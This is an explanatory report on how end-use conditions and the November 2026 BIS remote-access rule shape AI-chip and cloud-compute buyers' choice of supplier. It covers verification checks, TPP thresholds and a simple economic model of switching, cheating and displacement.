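# How end-use verification conditions affect which compute suppliers buyers choose

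## End-use conditions and what a buyer can do about them

AI chips are the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models, and compute is the computing power they provide. Some suppliers sell chips or compute to anyone who pays. Others sell only under an end-use condition, a term of sale or licence that limits who may use a product, where, or for what, and lets someone check compliance. Sellers of nuclear reactors and machine tools have worked under such terms for decades. Such terms are newer in the chip trade, and people disagree about their effect. Buyers may change their behaviour to get the product or switch to a supplier with less demanding terms, and the response may vary by buyer.

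In late November 2026, some neoclouds, specialised data-centre operators that buy AI chips and rent out the use of them, faced a condition of this kind. *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* (Singh) relays a CNBC report that companies selling the chips of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had told neoclouds to drop their Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Nvidia itself now wants a list of a neocloud's customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia has not published this requirement and declined to comment, so the details are second-hand.

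The sellers were reacting to a US rule that requires data centres abroad to get a licence before providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of dual-use goods. Sellers now have to ask about a data centre's customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

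A hypothetical operator in Japan that had promised a third of its capacity to a Chinese company would have passed Nvidia's own test before the rule, because Nvidia turned away only customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. By the end of November, the operator could lose the chips if it truthfully disclosed the same commitment.

### Who sells compute, and where a condition can attach

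Chips reach data centres by several routes. Nvidia sells some directly to the firms that will run them. Others go through distributors or through server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, which build the chips into complete machines. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors. These distributors rarely deal with end customers and instead work through smaller resellers scattered around the world.

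The last seller in the chain may hand over no hardware. AI data centres are so expensive to build that developers often rent computing capacity instead. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, use the term compute provider for any firm that makes computing resources available for AI work. The largest, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers, and neoclouds are smaller firms that do similar business. Their customers have remote access, meaning they use chips in someone else's data centre over a network without owning or receiving them. For years, the law treated renting differently from buying. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS advice that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

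A neocloud buys chips and rents them out, so it is both a buyer and a supplier. Part of the burden of any condition on its chips falls on its tenants, who never dealt with the chip seller. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a blog post by lawyers in the National Law Review, describes chip sellers' new duty as knowing their customer's customer.

Any of these sales can carry conditions, but sellers differ a good deal in how much control they keep afterwards. A designer with scarce chips can restrict even other firms' sales. When Nvidia decided in November 2026 to stop servers going to four Southeast Asian countries, Dell and Supermicro had to tell their own buyers, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story. Control is weakest over resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers bear no responsibility for what happens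 after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips, although sellers must follow up suspicious signs and may not deliberately ignore them. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but tracing chips through their records is hard without help from their governments, which may know very little themselves. Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

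A compute provider is in a much better position than a chip seller to check and enforce end-use conditions. It keeps the hardware, has billing details and basic data on how customers use the machines, and can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. A chip seller gives up most of this information and control on delivery.

Who imposes the condition also matters. Governments usually attach conditions to exports. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that BIS can write conditions into a licence for chips going abroad but has few ways to control data centres inside the United States, because a sale between companies operating there is not an export, even when the buyer has a foreign parent.

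Suppliers also set their own conditions. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia cut the list of Asian customers that may buy its AI chips by more than half and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a claim that cloud firms must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

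Conditions set by sellers and conditions set by the US government are hard to separate in practice. The sellers who refuse any neocloud with Chinese tenants go further than the law requires, yet they would hardly have done so without it. The difference still matters to a buyer, who can try a competitor if they dislike one company's condition. If the condition comes from the US government, every seller under US law must impose it, and a buyer who wants to avoid it needs a product outside the reach of that law.

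### What there is to check

Avellar and Grunewald divide verification into three kinds. End-location verification means checking where the hardware is, for instance by visiting the data centre and reading serial numbers. End-user verification means checking who the customer is. Much of this is know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a supplier looks into a customer's identity, ownership and business before and during a sale. End-use verification, the hardest of the three, means checking what the customer does with the hardware. A supplier can compare a customer's declared purpose with its known line of business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate that method's effectiveness as low.

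The Japanese operator could pass one check and fail another. Its chips are in the racks where it said they would be, so an inspector of locations finds nothing wrong. The trouble is the tenant. (Avellar and Grunewald would count a check on the tenant as end-user verification, since they include anyone who gets access to compute. BIS treats renting to a Chinese company as a forbidden end use of the operator's chips. The labels overlap, and little hangs on it.)

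The checks are meant to detect diversion, which is moving a product to a user, place or use that the conditions forbid. Diversion is a concern because AI chips are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Tan notes that customers rent compute for video games and financial simulations, and that the Pentagon uses the same chips in projects on automated targeting. A supplier cannot tell from the hardware which use a buyer has in mind, so it has to rely on assurances and on ways of testing them.

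### Five responses

A buyer who faces an end-use condition can comply with it. The Japanese operator would have to name its tenants and give up the Chinese one. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, so an operator there that complies may lose the income it counted on when it planned the building.

The buyer can instead switch to a less demanding supplier, meaning one that sells a comparable product but asks for fewer or weaker assurances (the term implies no bad intent). This could be a reseller of the same Nvidia chips, a Chinese chipmaker or, for a tenant, another data centre. Switching only works if the other supplier has something to sell, and in May 2026 Tan described Chinese providers as severely short of AI chips for export.

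Some buyers agree to end-use conditions and then secretly break them. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left for China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. For customers who rent compute, Tan mentions other methods, including shell companies that hide the real owner, private networks that mask a user's location, and splitting one large training job across several data centres.

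A neocloud cannot design a competitive chip of its own, but a very large company or a state can try. Beijing has required Chinese technology companies to use more domestically made chips, but progress is partial. According to a report carried by CNA, China's leading AI laboratories still depend heavily on Nvidia's processors for their flagship models, especially in the early stage of training, which takes the most compute.

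Finally, the buyer can go without. It postpones the project, trains a smaller model or leaves the business.

A buyer's response defeats an end-use condition if the forbidden use takes place anyway, whether or not the supplier makes the sale.

| Response | The supplier's sale | The forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and comply | Goes ahead | Does not take place |
| Switch supplier | Lost | Can take place, as far as the other product allows |
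| Accept and deceive | Goes ahead | Takes place, on the supplier's own product |
| Build its own | Lost | Can take place later, at whatever performance the buyer reaches |
| Go without | Lost | Does not take place |

Successful deception undermines an end-use condition the most, because the buyer gets the best hardware and the supplier believes the buyer is complying. Switching suppliers or building chips only partly defeats the condition, because the buyer may end up with slower chips, or with good ones three years late. The people who wrote the condition may consider that loss enough.

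The table leaves out two complications. First, many buyers never intended the forbidden use. If such a buyer switches suppliers to avoid the paperwork, no harm follows directly, but the original supplier loses any say over what the buyer does later. Second, a buyer may have customers of its own. When the Japanese operator complies by turning away its Chinese tenant, the tenant has the same five options. The operator's compliance achieves the condition's purpose only if the tenant does not find the same compute elsewhere.

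### Two claims about the effect

Supporters of conditions argue that they give the supplier, and the government behind it, influence over buyers. They reason that a buyer who needs a product and cannot find its equal will make promises to get it, and will mostly keep them if it wants to buy again. Tan makes a version of this argument about remote access. As long as Chinese firms can rent the best chips abroad, an offer to sell them slightly weaker ones under conditions gives little leverage. If they could no longer rent those chips, the same offer would become a bargaining tool. Tan adds that Washington has already bargained with its licensing power, when it suspended newly expanded export controls partly in return for continued access to Chinese rare earths.

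Opponents argue that conditions send buyers to less demanding suppliers. Cloud firms do most of the customer vetting, which raises their costs and loses them revenue, and foreign-owned data centres may come to find Chinese chips more convenient. Southeast Asian countries that turned away from US chips might also drop US technical standards. Nvidia has long argued that broad access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology. Even Heim and colleagues, who want compute providers to verify what their customers do, say the scheme depends on adoption by many countries, since AI work could otherwise move to places with laxer rules.

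The two claims contradict each other less than their supporters suggest. Both depend on how good the next-best supplier is and how much it can deliver. A buyer has little choice but to comply if nobody else sells comparable chips, but once somebody does, the condition mostly drives buyers away. Which claim holds can also change over time. Tan reports an argument against using cloud controls early, which is that the US can use them only once because doing so speeds up China's effort to do without American chips. On that account, a condition could bring influence this year and lose customers some years later, so there would be evidence for both claims.

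A fall in the supplier's revenue doesn't show whether the forbidden use has stopped. Faisal cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. A loss of that size could mean that Chinese firms are going without, or that they are buying from Huawei or another rival. The supplier loses the sale in three of the five responses, but the forbidden use reliably stops in only one of those three. A buyer who deceives the supplier still makes the purchase, so the sales figures don't reveal the deception.

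Part of a fall in Nvidia's sales may not come from buyers' decisions. Nvidia itself halted servers for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, and nobody knew whether the halt was temporary. CNA cites Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to provide compute to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some of the project's bankers stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance may drop the deal. If it does, Nvidia could lose a sale even though neither Aolani nor ByteDance had rejected an end-use condition. Whether ByteDance then rents compute elsewhere, uses Chinese chips or trains less would be more informative than the lost sale, but Nvidia's accounts will not include it.

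Steady revenue is no better as evidence. Demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply, so chips that one buyer is barred from having can go to another. Sellers began looking for new customers within days of the rule, and thousands of Nvidia B300 chips bought for data centres with Chinese tenants turned up on the resale market. Total sales could stay level even if the condition succeeded and the Chinese tenants lost their access. Sales to China have also fallen while Chinese customers kept their access. After Washington stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, demand plummeted in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where, as National Law Review recounts, new data centres provided the compute to Chinese customers over a network. No rival chipmaker gained from that shift, and the customers went on using American chips. To judge a condition, one has to follow the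 buyers and, above all, find the displacement rate, which is the share of lost sales that reappears as sales by other suppliers to the same buyers.

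## What compute suppliers ask of buyers and how the answers are checked

How a buyer responds to a condition depends partly on what the supplier asks and how likely anyone is to notice a false answer. Suppose the Japanese operator orders 3,000 H100s, Nvidia chips for AI data centres, and has promised 1,000 of them to its Chinese tenant. The supplier can question the operator before signing, track the shipment, and check the machines once they are running.

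Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that could be in place within about a year, some of them already in use, and rate how well each would work.

| Check | Who does it | What the buyer has to provide | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use statement compared with line of business | Supplier or cloud provider collects it, auditor compares | Its business, planned work and locations | Low |
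| Enhanced KYC check | Supplier or auditor | Names of owners and executives | Medium |
| Audit of the supplier's KYC checks | Auditor, then BIS | Nothing more, but BIS sees its file | Medium |
| Shipping records | Supplier, auditor or BIS | Delivery and warehouse records | Low |
| Site inspection | BIS or auditor | Entry to the building, staff to escort visitors | High |
| Inspection by fixed camera | BIS or auditor | Cameras in the building | Medium |
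| Video walkthrough | BIS or auditor | Staff to carry a camera | Medium |
| Random return of chips | BIS or auditor | A few chips, at short notice | High |
| Location by signal delay | Chip maker builds it, supplier or buyer runs it | Chips that answer test signals | High |
| Audit of compute per cloud customer | Cloud provider compiles, BIS or auditor reviews | Each customer's usage | Medium |

A high rating means even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would find the check hard to evade. A medium rating means a sophisticated buyer has ways to evade it, and a low rating means a moderately resourced buyer could defeat it without help. The ratings are based on judgement, not tests. The auditors are partly hypothetical, since BIS has no scheme for accrediting them.

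The three checks rated high all verify where the chips are. Checks on who uses the chips, or for what, are rated medium at best, and the US rule of November 2026 is mostly about users.

### Before the sale

The order begins with a declaration in which the operator states its line of business, the work it expects to run and where the machines will be, and acknowledges the prohibited uses. A reviewer then compares the declaration with company registers, annual reports and other public records. A biology laboratory that orders an unusually large amount of compute would stand out. Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors with local expertise make the comparison, because records are hard to obtain in some countries and customers can falsify the records they provide. This step requires little more than paperwork from both sides, but a front company with a plausible business would pass it.

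The Japanese operator would pass the declaration honestly, because renting out chips is a cloud company's normal business. The declaration exposes the problem only if the supplier also asks about tenants.

The next check is on ownership. Exporters already collect a customer's name, address, date of incorporation and accounts, but mostly check no further. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose that suppliers also identify parent companies, the people who ultimately own the shares and the size of each stake, then search for those names on the government's lists of restricted parties. (The best known is BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence for specified goods.) The supplier bears most of the cost. To reduce the staff time needed, they suggest commercial platforms that search corporate filings automatically, although these miss anything absent from their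 data. The check also covers ownership only at the time it is done, so the supplier would not learn from it if the customer changed hands a year after delivery.

The ownership test for a buyer depends on which rule applies. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed a rule that would extend the restrictions on listed parties to foreign companies they own. The rule is now due to apply from 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the threshold is 50 per cent and that listed parties' stakes are added together, so 30 per cent held by one listed company and 20 per cent by another would be enough. Control without ownership would not count. The remote-access rule covers any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, whether or not the company is on a list, and data centres are expected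 to check for control as well as ownership. From January 2027, a supplier may have to check the same shareholders under both rules.

Suppliers can also pass some of this checking on to buyers. For example, terms published in the Federal Register for certain chip sales to China make the buyer responsible for screening out unauthorised remote users.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can audit a supplier's checks using the reports the supplier files on each customer above a certain size. BIS compares these reports with export licences and shipping data to find customers for whom a report is missing, because a supplier that dislikes scrutiny could fail to report a customer.

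### What counts as knowledge

A supplier has a legal reason to ask these questions even when nobody has told it to. Many US export restrictions apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use, which, as Jones Day explains, includes awareness that one is highly probable. A seller who thinks the chips will very likely end up with a forbidden user therefore needs a licence or has to refuse the sale, even without proof of diversion.

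Before a sale, a seller has to follow up on warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. Avellar and Grunewald's examples include an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs and a request for a configuration unsuited to the declared location. BIS also bans "self-blinding", or avoiding information that would count as knowledge. For instance, a company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from talking about end use.

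The ban gives cautious sellers a reason to ask honest and dishonest buyers the same questions and to keep the answers on file. Without it, the sellers who asked the least would have an advantage under the knowledge standard.

For sales to data centres, the November rule also requires a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers and be able to produce it for BIS. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier can rebut the presumption only by resolving the doubt before the sale. The rule's wording, quoted in National Law Review, treats "declining" and "being unable" alike. The presumption therefore applies whether an operator is hiding something, has promised its tenants confidentiality, or rents through a broker and doesn't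 know who the tenants are.

### From the warehouse to the data centre

Once the chips leave the warehouse, an auditor, BIS or the supplier's own compliance staff can check the paperwork against the sale. They pick a random sample of chips and follow it through the licence, purchase order, invoice, carrier's tracking data and warehouse receipts. The quantities, names and destinations should agree throughout. BIS already has the power to do this, although Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does. They expect software to read most of the documents, which would keep costs down for everyone.

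The rating is still low because people can forge documents and tracing ends at the first resale, so the check mostly confirms that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to a forbidden customer.

A site inspection gives much better evidence. The operator sends a rack map and an inventory beforehand, and inspectors then compare serial numbers on a random sample of machines with their records. After the alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald add that inspectors should confirm that the equipment runs, examine the labels for tampering and check the identity of whoever shows them round. Inspections take staff and travel, and the buyer has to let strangers into a building where its customers' work is running. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend them for high-risk exports rather than routinely.

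Inspectors also need a list to check against. BIS's records show how many chips a company has received over the years, which may differ from what is in the building today. BIS required inventory logs and half-yearly reports from members of its Data Center Validated End-User programme, which approved data centres in advance, but the November rule abolished the programme.

Video inspection is cheaper, and uses either fixed cameras that transmit from the data centre or a camera that an employee carries wherever the auditor directs. Both methods get a medium rating, mainly because AI tools can now generate convincing live video. Auditors can make faking harder by making unscripted requests during the session.

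The most unusual of the ten checks is the random return request. BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips are in another country will struggle to meet the deadline. A few requests can reveal that chips are missing. If a share *d* of a large shipment is missing and BIS requests *n* chips at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If a tenth of the chips are missing, 20 requests will include at least one missing chip about 88 per cent of the time.

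The burden on buyers looks tolerable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, an owner of 2,000 such chips would already replace about nine a year, and BIS could lend replacements while it examines the originals. The burden on the government would be greater, because it would need a register of every chip and its owner, secure storage at its diplomatic posts and staff who can recognise a substitute chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

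### Once the chips are running

A chip that is running and connected to a network can help prove its location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a test signal and times the reply. Each advanced AI chip holds a unique cryptographic key that it can use to sign the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after two milliseconds puts the chip within roughly 200 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is less informative because an indirect route or a busy network also causes delay. The method therefore needs several servers close to the places that matter.

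Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. These are the only cost estimates they give for any of the ten checks. The chip maker would pay, and they consider the sums small compared with a large chip maker's profits. This check does not require the buyer to admit inspectors or provide documents.

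The method cannot locate a chip in a crate, so if a chip were diverted between export and installation, the only sign would be that it never reported. A determined opponent could also distort the timing or take control of one of the servers. Avellar and Grunewald still give the method a high rating, and would use it as a first alarm to show inspectors which building to visit. Developers have tried a rudimentary version on the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is building its own version, which it describes as opt-in and which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell, a later generation of its chips.

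The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would remove that choice by compelling the Commerce Secretary to require location verification for exported advanced chips. It does not specify a technique, so signal delay is one candidate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as pending in September. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

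None of these location checks would expose the Japanese operator's tenant, but the last check in the table could. In an audit of compute per customer, the cloud provider works out how much computing each customer has done, from its allocation logs and bills:

compute used = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. A tenant that ran 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider would report such totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year.

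The provider does most of the work in this audit, while the customer gives up some privacy about the size of its projects. The audit's main weakness is that a customer can rent from several providers, each of which sees only its own part. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They also expected the audit to become useful only if BIS restricted what cloud providers may rent out. In July 2026, BIS did not restrict this directly.

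### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS imposed such a restriction four months later. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

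Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The provision also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, names 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Venezuela. (National Law Review counts 22.) China matters most for the AI chip trade. BIS decides each licence application case by case.

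The amount is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip performance used in US export rules. It multiplies a chip's peak number of operations, in trillions a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is the figure National Law Review gives for the chip. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so the threshold in H100s is:

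12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

A data centre can therefore give Chinese companies the use of up to 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. The number is lower for newer chips. By National Law Review's estimates, 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips would exceed the threshold, as would four of the large racks that hold 72 each.

TPP measures capacity at one moment, whereas the audit formula above adds up work over time. A Chinese tenant with 1,000 H100s for a weekend is over the threshold, while one with 700 for five years is under it, although the second can do far more computing. The capacity limit is easy to check in a data centre with fixed tenants, by counting the chips assigned to each, but much harder to apply where hundreds of customers share machines from hour to hour. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas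 Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies will have to devise a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers.

The threshold counts the computing power that restricted companies can use, not the size of the shipment. If the Japanese operator rents 1,000 H100s to its Chinese tenant, that tenant can use about 15.8 million TPP. Under the wording that National Law Review quotes, the supplier would then need a licence to send that data centre any further server, even one for a local hospital. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to ask about every tenant.

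BIS also takes the view that an older control, from 2023, already covered some rentals. That control requires a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now reads the phrase to include a data centre where one such entity uses more than half of the compute. The two tests catch different data centres:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Share | TPP provided | Older test (over 50%) | New test (over 12 million) |
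|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 6.3 million | Passes | Passes |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Needs a licence | Passes |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 33% | 15.8 million | Passes | Needs a licence |

The third row describes the Japanese operator. The older test mainly affects small data centres with one dominant tenant, while the new one reaches large operators for which Chinese customers are a small part of the business. BIS says its reading of the older control has applied since 2023 and that companies that violated it should report themselves. Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about past arrangements are open to challenge.

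An operator cannot escape the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips among linked data centres, because the rule adds up their compute. Data centres are linked if a physical or digital network joins them so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, which is roughly how most large cloud companies run their sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find no clear answer to whether an operator must also add up the compute of separate tenants. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each have about 6.3 million TPP apiece and 12.7 million together.

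Other provisions cover tenants' customers and later changes in how chips are used. A tenant from an unrestricted country counts if it trains AI models for a company in a restricted one, takes part in training them or provides models to such a company, so the operator has to ask its tenants about their customers. If an operator buys chips for permitted work and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement.

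For the buyer, much of the work is rewriting contracts. Katten advises operators to obtain statements from tenants about how they will use the compute, to prohibit use by restricted companies and resale to them, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate. Lenders to data centres should add export checks to their own reviews. BIS estimates that its standard licence application takes 29.7 minutes to complete, but gathering evidence that would persuade BIS will take far longer.

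A data centre that already provided a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. A pending application is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the rule doesn't define "significant volume", although WilmerHale take BIS to mean the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale add that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions", which an operator with all the chips it needs may fear less than one that is still expanding.

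The one exception based on use covers compute that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. This compute needs no licence if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or other new content don't qualify. Katten advises companies to confirm the exception before relying on it, because the rule's introduction seems to give operators of recommender systems only 90 days.

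### Five countries, and who is exempt

A separate provision applies to the destination, whatever the chips are for. Advanced AI chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. When it reviews an application, BIS considers how good the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. (Holland &amp; Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which the other law firms' summaries of the rule do not list.)

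Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. Their suppliers instead send BIS a monthly report listing each transaction's parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity. If a Malaysian neocloud and the Malaysian subsidiary of an American one ordered the same servers, the local company's supplier would have to wait for a licence, while the subsidiary's supplier would file a report. Customers who need compute quickly might well prefer to rent it from the American subsidiary.

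The exemption covers only the five-country requirement. WilmerHale stresses that the data-centre control has no exception for American operators abroad, so neither landlord could rent 758 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence. Chips installed in data centres inside the United States have not left the country, and National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover compute rented from those data centres.

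The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to avoid suppliers' conditions by designing its own chips and having a foreign factory produce them. If the designer or its parent is in China or another specified country, the factory loses some of the ways it could show that an advanced chip is not a restricted data-centre product. The designer generally needs BIS's approval or authorisation instead.

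Some lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale points out that BIS earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed legislation to get that power. Congress has not passed the bill. An operator deciding whether to give up a tenant with a seven-year contract has to guess whether the rule will last seven years.

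### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control where AI compute goes. The earlier rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of certain AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted safety and security measures. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

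Under the Diffusion Rule, a customer could have received 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The November rule's threshold is less than half of that, and WilmerHale expect more companies to cross it. But the Diffusion Rule counted all the chips a customer bought, while the November rule counts only what companies from restricted countries can use. A Japanese or German operator with no such customers can buy any number of chips without a licence, provided it can show who its customers are. The November rule is therefore a lighter burden than the Diffusion Rule would have been for most buyers outside the five added countries, but a heavier one for an operator with a large Chinese tenant.

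BIS kept an older provision under which US controls also apply to many advanced chips made abroad with American technology, even after a foreign company has built them into a server. Buyers therefore can't avoid the controls by buying Nvidia chips inside a foreign-made server.

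## How a condition changes a buyer's choice of supplier

Such rules and checks take a buyer's time and money and reduce its privacy. Whether these burdens make it change supplier depends on its other options. A small model can illustrate how, but its numbers are invented and it does not estimate the chip market.

A buyer compares four options and picks the one that leaves it best off:

- keep to the condition: value of the chip − price − cost of complying
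- buy from a rival: value of the rival's chip − price − cost of switching
- accept the condition and break it: value of the chip − price − expected penalty
- buy nothing: 0

A buyer who obeys a condition gets value from the chip only through its permitted uses. Complying burdens the buyer with forms, inspections, delay and disclosure, while switching suppliers requires work such as adapting software and testing new machines. The expected penalty for a breach is the probability of detection multiplied by what the buyer would lose if caught.

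Suppose a supplier sells a chip for 60 under a condition that forbids a certain use, and the chip's full value to a buyer is 100. A rival sells a slower chip for 40 without conditions, which is worth 60 to a buyer and costs 10 to switch to. One buyer is honest, meaning that it never intended the forbidden use. Another gets 50 of the first chip's 100 in value from that use. Complying with the condition costs either buyer 5.

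| Option | Honest buyer | Buyer with a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the condition | 100 − 60 − 5 = 35 | 50 − 60 − 5 = −15 |
| Buy from the rival | 60 − 40 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 40 − 10 = 10 |
| Break the condition | No reason to | 100 − 60 − expected penalty |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 |

The honest buyer stays with its supplier because that purchase leaves it 35 ahead after all costs, compared with 10 from the rival. It would leave only if the cost of complying exceeded 30. If the rival improves its chip until it is worth 80 at the same price, the buyer's gain from switching rises to 30, and the most it would bear in compliance costs falls to 10. Under a condition that costs the buyer 20, the supplier would therefore keep the sale before the rival's improvement but lose it afterwards.

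The buyer with the forbidden use values the rival's offer at 10 and compliance at −15, so it prefers the rival. It could also cheat, which is worth 40 minus the expected penalty and so beats the rival's offer if that penalty is below 30. If the penalty for being caught is 200, a 15 per cent chance of detection makes the two options equally attractive. If the rival has sold out, the buyer's next-best option is worth nothing, and the chance of detection must reach 20 per cent to offset the gain from cheating. A shortage of rival chips therefore stops buyers from switching but gives them more reason to cheat, so a supplier without competitors needs better checks.

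A company that builds its own chips becomes its own rival supplier, but with a high upfront cost and a delay. Suppose the design costs 10,000, and each chip costs 30 to make and is worth 60. The company gains 30 per chip, 20 more than if it bought from the rival, so the project pays off only if the company needs more than 500 chips. If the delay lowers each chip's value to 40, the company gains no more per chip than it would by buying, so it never recovers the design cost. If the rival were also sold out, the project would pay off again, but only if the company needed more than 1,000 chips.

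### The displacement rate

As a fraction, the displacement rate is:

displacement rate = units bought from other suppliers instead ÷ units the original suppliers lost

Capability-weighted displacement is the displacement rate measured in usable performance instead of units. Suppose 100 buyers have a forbidden use worth 50, each would have bought one chip, and all of them leave. If the rival can serve them all, the displacement rate is 100 per cent. If value is also a fair measure of performance, the rival's chips provide 60 per cent of the performance of the chips they replace, so capability-weighted displacement is 60 per cent. If the rival can fill only 30 per cent of the orders, the displacement rate falls to 30 per cent, capability-weighted displacement falls to 18 per cent, and 70 buyers get no chip.

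A supplier's shareholders will mostly care about displacement measured in units, while a government that wants to slow down a weapons programme should care about displacement measured in capability. The two figures can differ a lot because buyers may make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Five of the rival's chips do the work of three of the original ones, provided no performance is lost in combining them. A buyer who replaces three with five produces displacement of 167 per cent in units and 100 per cent in capability.

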